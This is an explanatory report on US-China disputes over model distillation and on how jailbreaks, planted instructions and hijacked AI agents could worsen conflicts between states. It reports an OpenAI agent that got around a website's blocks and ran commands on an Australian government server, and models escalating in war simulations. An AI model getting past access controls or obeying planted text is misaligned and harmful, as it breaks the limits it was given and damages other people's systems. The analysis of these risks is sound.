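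The US government makes a much stronger claim. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese firms. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but Lambert considers quantity a crude measure of impact. They also say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

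Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but gives no figures. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs, especially with programming and tasks that use software tools. The stronger claim, that they couldn't compete without it, remains unproven.

### China's reply and the accusers' interests

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American firms also use, sometimes on Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms.

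Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique. It objects to the fake accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning, and the ministry's reported statement addresses neither. An American firm that trains on a model a Chinese company has released for anyone to download is also doing something different from a lab that uses stolen payment cards to access a closed model.

The ministry's legal objection is stronger. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports action against distillation, but concludes that existing American laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably inadequate against it. The charge of double standards also has some basis. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American AI companies face several lawsuits from media organisations and artists who say the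 companies trained on their work without permission. Lambert adds that developers' terms have long barred people from using a model's answers to build competing models, but that no action has followed against smaller developers. This does not excuse fraud, but it makes it harder for American companies to present themselves simply as victims.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation. It competes with cheaper Chinese models and has consistently supported export controls on advanced chips. In its February post, Anthropic argues that Chinese progress shouldn't count as evidence that the controls have failed, because it depends significantly on copying. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation again in July while calling for tighter controls.

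OpenAI and Google describe similar behaviour. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal website Just Security. Both companies also compete with the Chinese labs, but each can see its own traffic, so their reports lend some support to Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and other account data, which outsiders can't check. It says some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

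The evidence for state direction is the weakest part of the case. The security agencies say the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but awareness does not establish that the government ordered or paid for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, and reported no direct attacks on its models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks.

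The forwarded customer requests are also hard to reconcile with close state control. Moonshot sent Claude surveillance data from a user Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, including footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for Chinese police. A government running these operations would hardly have wanted such material to reach an American company. The Chinese government might still have tolerated copying that benefits its industry without knowing how the labs did it.

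The copying belongs to the contest mainly because the US government treats it as a threat to national security and the Chinese government defends the companies. Nobody has shown that a state body wrote, ordered or paid for the prompts, so on the public evidence the copying is not an act between states.

### What Washington has done

The US government has repeatedly accused Chinese labs in 2026 but has so far punished none of them for distillation. In a White House memo on 23 April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign campaigns of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In July, a top White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling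 Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Treats foreign distillation as a national security threat | Issued |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Orders an assessment, creates a public list of offenders and authorises sanctions | Committee approved it in April; not law by mid-November |
| Security agencies' advisory, September | Advises companies on detection and defence | Published; not binding |
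| AI Cyber Defense Act | Tells NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation | Proposed in October |

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is the strongest of these measures. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would also let the government put offenders on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts their access to American technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

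Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. The public list could also depend on what AI companies disclose rather than on independently verified evidence, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). This is a serious flaw because the accusers have commercial interests, and their private records could help put a competitor under sanctions. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for every accusation.

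The security agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the text is less useful for training. If a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

The administration has been more cautious about penalties than about accusations. In June, it held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the step, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October, it had still not put any developer of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, it blacklisted Apex, an Alibaba unit in Singapore, but over the alleged diversion of restricted chips. Alibaba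 denies that Apex diverted any and says it will fight the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

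## How could hostile prompting make a conflict between states worse?

Hostile prompting is unlikely to start a conflict between states, but it could add confusion to one already under way. The greatest danger is probably that an attacker could take over an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) and make it break into another country's systems. Nobody has publicly shown a state doing this with an agent that someone else was running. Governments have reacted angrily to chatbots' political answers, but those answers seem to have come mostly from ordinary questions.

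### How governments have reacted to chatbots

On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some posts by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Turkish authorities accused Grok of insulting President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The order covered only about 50 posts, according to a Turkish law scholar cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), although some headlines called it a ban on Grok.

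The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Grok posted the insults while replying to users on X. Some of those users may have been goading it. But xAI had just updated Grok, which was also praising Hitler at the time, according to Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan*. The company later apologised and blamed instructions that had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering. Users therefore had few restrictions to overcome, so hostile prompting was probably not the main cause.

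In September, a Turkish court went further than the earlier order and ordered a block on Grok's whole X account to protect national security and public order, although Grok was still accessible when the news came out (bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*). After Grok insulted Polish politicians in July 2025, Poland's digital affairs minister instead announced that the government would report it to the European Commission.

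India's government came into dispute with Google in February 2024, after a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. This was not a jailbreak, since Gemini had not refused to answer. A journalist complained that Gemini had given no clear answer about other leaders. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, then said the reply broke India's IT rules and several provisions of its criminal code, as Deccan Herald (2024) reported. The government later issued an advisory telling AI platforms to label their systems as fallible and warn users about inaccurate answers (Internet Governance Project (2024)).

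Restrictions on DeepSeek have mostly concerned data and security. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, none of which depended on a jailbroken answer.

In the disputes over Grok and Gemini, officials blamed the companies. None publicly accused another state of writing the prompts or treated the answers as US government policy.

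### An answer mistaken for official policy

A user could get a Chinese chatbot to write that China will blockade Taiwan next month, then post the reply without the prompt. This would affect a crisis only if officials abroad believed the chatbot had information about Beijing's plans and acted before checking.

Users can get Chinese models to contradict the government, so a chatbot's statement does not prove that anyone approved it. But some people might assume approval because Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold official values, and a minister in a hurry may not know better. In the Indian case, a minister made a serious public accusation based on one screenshot.

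A screenshot is especially weak evidence because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The policy expert Pranesh Prakash made this point about Gemini, quoted in Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*. If a model gives an alarming answer only 1% of the time, someone who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and can then publish only that answer.

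This is still an unlikely way for a crisis to get worse. Governments can learn what a rival is planning from diplomats, satellites and spies, or by calling the rival directly. A chatbot's answer also can't legally bind a state, because a public declaration does so only if someone with the authority to commit the state intends it to.

The risk would be greater with a chatbot run by a government. A company can't easily disown what its chatbot says. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer because its chatbot had given him false information about fares. A foreign ministry whose chatbot threatened a neighbouring country would have similar trouble disowning the threat. If it had kept a record, it could publish the full conversation to show that a user had provoked the threat.

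### An attack blamed on the wrong state

Hidden instructions give investigators little evidence of who wrote them. Malware contains thousands of lines of code that investigators can compare with earlier attacks, but an injection may be a single sentence, and the attacker can have a model write it in any language. The web server that hosted the injection may offer better clues, unless the attacker broke into somebody else's site.

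Motive can also mislead a state about who wrote a hostile prompt. In the earlier example of a fire at a port, a hidden line told AI models to blame a neighbouring country. The neighbour would naturally suspect the government whose port had burned, but a third state that wanted the two to quarrel could have written the same line.

Hackers have tried this kind of deception before. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The hackers had copied features of North Korean malware, and researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that one of the most convincing similarities was forged. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

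The Olympic case is also the best reason not to worry too much, because the false trail did not lead South Korea to retaliate against the North, and investigators eventually identified the Russians. Governments usually take months to publicly blame a state for a cyberattack. Blaming the wrong state becomes dangerous when the damage is serious and leaders feel they can't wait, which a few slanted chatbot answers are unlikely to cause.

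The best evidence of an injection is usually the AI company's record of what its model read and did. If an American company's records pointed to China, Beijing could dismiss them as evidence from its opponent. Even full records may not establish who ordered an attack, as some of the influence operations on ChatGPT and Claude showed.

### Bans that lead to more bans

The most likely result of hostile prompting is tighter control over chatbots. If Beijing decided that foreigners were organising jailbreaks of Chinese apps, it could order stricter filters and identity checks, which would mainly burden Chinese users.

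Hostile prompting would become an escalation between states if the other government responded. China already keeps Western chatbots out, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers, so neither side has much left to ban in retaliation. When governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security but announced no matching ban.

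A response could instead affect trade. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States punishes Chinese firms for distillation. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. A country that blocked an American chatbot for insulting its president could therefore face an economic penalty far out of proportion to the original dispute.

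However, governments can keep disputes over AI separate from disputes over trade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI incidents in September 2026 without bringing in export controls on chips. Trade retaliation over a chatbot is possible, but both governments have strong economic reasons to avoid it.

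### An agent that breaks into foreign systems

A hijacked agent can run commands and send data as well as write text. It can cause serious harm only if it obeys the hidden instructions, has enough access to do damage, and is not stopped in time.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that nobody had hijacked broke into an Australian government website. According to *Press conference* (2026), a transcript of Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's remarks in New York, OpenAI's research team was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. When the website repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

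Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts released by the government to describe a breach by an AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then moved to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

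The damage was slight. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the data consisted of aggregated statistics and that the agent had accessed no individual's medical records.

The delay was more worrying:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
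| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |

On the public evidence, OpenAI's researchers gave the agent a normal task and it chose an unacceptable method, so this was not hostile prompting. But one of the first questions journalists asked Albanese was whether a state was behind it. If Australia had detected the break-in during June, its investigators would have had to answer that question without OpenAI's records, because OpenAI apparently didn't yet know about the incident.

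We can only infer what would have happened with a different agent. If the intrusion had come from an agent on a Chinese company's servers, Australian officials would probably have considered Chinese espionage first. If a third country had hijacked that agent through a web page, the evidence would have been in the Chinese company's logs, which Australia could not have demanded or easily trusted. A hijacked agent could therefore carry out a real intrusion that appeared to come from the wrong country.

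Australia's response was restrained. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether to involve the police. The dispute stayed between a government and a company. But the two countries are close allies and the stolen data was harmless, so the case is weak evidence of how rivals would respond if an agent disabled a power station.

### What international law forbids

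No treaty deals specifically with hostile prompting, so lawyers would apply the general rules on sovereignty and non-intervention. The best-known guide to how these rules apply online is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is influential but doesn't bind any state.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. According to the manual, one state violates another's sovereignty if its cyber operation causes physical damage there, stops equipment from working, or interferes with inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. The experts disagreed about smaller effects, such as altering data without breaking anything. Most did not consider spying unlawful in itself. Some governments are more sceptical, and Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that there is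 no separate rule of sovereignty for a cyber operation to break.

The principle of non-intervention protects decisions that each state is free to make for itself, including its choice of political system and its foreign policy. In the leading case, *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming, training and financing the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that coercion "defines, and indeed forms the very essence of, prohibited intervention". An operation therefore breaches the principle only if it concerns one of the protected decisions and uses coercion. Persuasion, criticism and ordinary propaganda do not normally breach it, even when they are dishonest.

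No international court has ruled on hostile prompting or planted text aimed at AI models. The following answers are inferences from the general rules, and assume that a state carried out the act:

| Act | Violation of sovereignty? | Unlawful intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a foreign chatbot for forbidden text | Probably not, because nothing stops working | No, because it coerces nobody |
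| Giving citizens jailbreaks to avoid their government's censorship | Disputed | Probably not; it affects a protected decision but doesn't force one |
| Planting a false news report | Normally not | Normally not, because it is propaganda |
| Planting false voting instructions | Probably, if it disrupts the election | Possibly, if it stops people from voting |
| Hijacking an agent to copy government files | Disputed; it resembles spying | No |
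| Hijacking an agent to shut down a foreign system | Yes, on the manual's view | Only if it is meant to force a protected decision |

China would probably reject the answers on censorship. It has long claimed a broad right to control information within its borders, and it could argue that foreign jailbreaks interfere with a governmental function. That argument is difficult to make because the government can still keep its rules, change its filters and punish companies that break the rules.

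If a state had sent the agent that entered the Medicare portal, most of its actions would have resembled spying. The test file is harder to classify because creating it changed a government server but apparently disrupted nothing, and the manual's experts could not agree about such minor effects.

Legal responsibility also depends on whether the actions of a private person or company can be attributed to a state. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not hold the United States responsible for every abuse by the Contras, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control over the operations involved. On the same reasoning, a government that merely welcomes an activist's jailbreak isn't responsible for it, and the United States isn't responsible for OpenAI's agent just because OpenAI is American. If a foreign state hijacks an American agent, that state is responsible.

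The United States might still have a duty to act. According to the manual, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm another country's rights. The Medicare breach caused no such harm, but a government that knew an agent on its territory was attacking a foreign hospital and did nothing would be in a much weaker legal position.

A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are proportionate responses that would otherwise be unlawful. It may aim them only at the responsible state, so a victim that retaliates against the wrong country may break the law too. A state may use military force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and a jailbreak or planted article falls far short of one.

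Since most hostile prompting is probably lawful under international law, a victim state can usually respond only with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as banning an app or expelling a diplomat. This is another reason to expect restrictions on chatbots to be the usual form of retaliation.

### Why cyberattacks seldom escalate

Research on cyber conflict gives good reason to think that hostile prompting will seldom make a conflict worse. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other, and most of the incidents were minor.

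Cyberattacks don't seem to have driven the fighting even during wars. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with physical violence in Ukraine and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to battlefield events.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that cyber operations tend not to suit a government that wants to hit back quickly and visibly. A serious attack requires access to the target, which can take months to get, and its effects are often limited and hard to predict.

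Public opinion may also make it easier for leaders to show restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), a survey experiment with Americans, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that people were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other kinds of attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

Most hostile prompting causes less damage than the operations in these studies, so the case for low risk should apply even more strongly to it. But researchers can count only incidents that became public, and governments may have retaliated in secret. A decade with few serious escalations also doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

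### Do autonomous agents weaken the case?

AI agents remove some of the practical obstacles that Borghard and Lonergan describe. In the GTG-1002 campaign, hackers used a false pretext to get Claude's help, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators stepped in only at a few important points. If finding a way into a system takes hours instead of months, a government can respond to an attack while its leaders are still angry.

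Agents can also act without anyone deciding to attack. Historically, restraint came partly from officials who chose limited targets and avoided dangerous ones. A hijacked agent may go well beyond what the hijacker wanted. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal although nobody is reported to have asked it to break in. But the victim sees only the intrusion and may assume that someone ordered it.

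This weakens the case for low risk but does not refute it. An agent can carry out an attack on its own, but people still normally decide how their country responds. Australia had plenty of time to investigate before its prime minister spoke. The public may also remain reluctant to use force over a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent, although Kreps and Schneider did not ask about AI agents.

The risk would grow further if governments also delegated the response to AI models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries in a simulation. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and a simulation has none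 of the consequences of a real war. Still, if two automated systems responded to each other's mistakes, governments could lose the delay that has helped them stay calm.

Hostile prompting would be particularly dangerous if a language model advised a president during a crisis or controlled the response to an attack. An attacker who planted a false report of an incoming strike would then have to persuade only the model, rather than the president. There is no public evidence that a government has given a language model that much authority.

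### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new one (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

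In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American announcement called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese version used the usual term (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

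Neither government defined "incident" in its published summary. Stan pointed out this gap in the White House fact sheet (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A week after the agreement, Bessent was still preparing to propose how notification would work, on the assumption that Beijing would accept (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, 2026).

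Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue's aims on 10 November, shortly before the next summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). After returning, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

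Neither government has published anything that mentions jailbreaks, planted text or hijacked agents. Whether the channel covers them depends on how officials interpret "incident". If they use Bessent's original standard of a threat to national security, a hijacked agent that disrupted a power grid would presumably qualify, while a rude answer about Xi would not. Planted propaganda is closer to the "malicious use" of AI that Xi wants the two countries to guard against. But each side accuses the other of spreading propaganda, so they are unlikely to agree on what deserves an alert.

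The channel could be useful for a hijacked agent even without a precise definition. A government that discovered an attack coming from its own territory could warn the other side before being blamed. A denial alone would do little to convince the other side, because a guilty government would deny the attack too. Sharing the agent's logs would be more convincing, but the company would have to find the problem first, and OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare breach.

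If both governments kept the promise on military decisions, a person could question a false report before it led to an attack. The promise would not stop anyone from planting the report, and a person who sees only an AI system's summary may approve its recommendation without questioning it.

Other countries are not part of either arrangement. Turkey, India and Poland had to deal directly with American companies, and Australia learned about the Medicare breach from an email that its staff did not notice for a day and a half.
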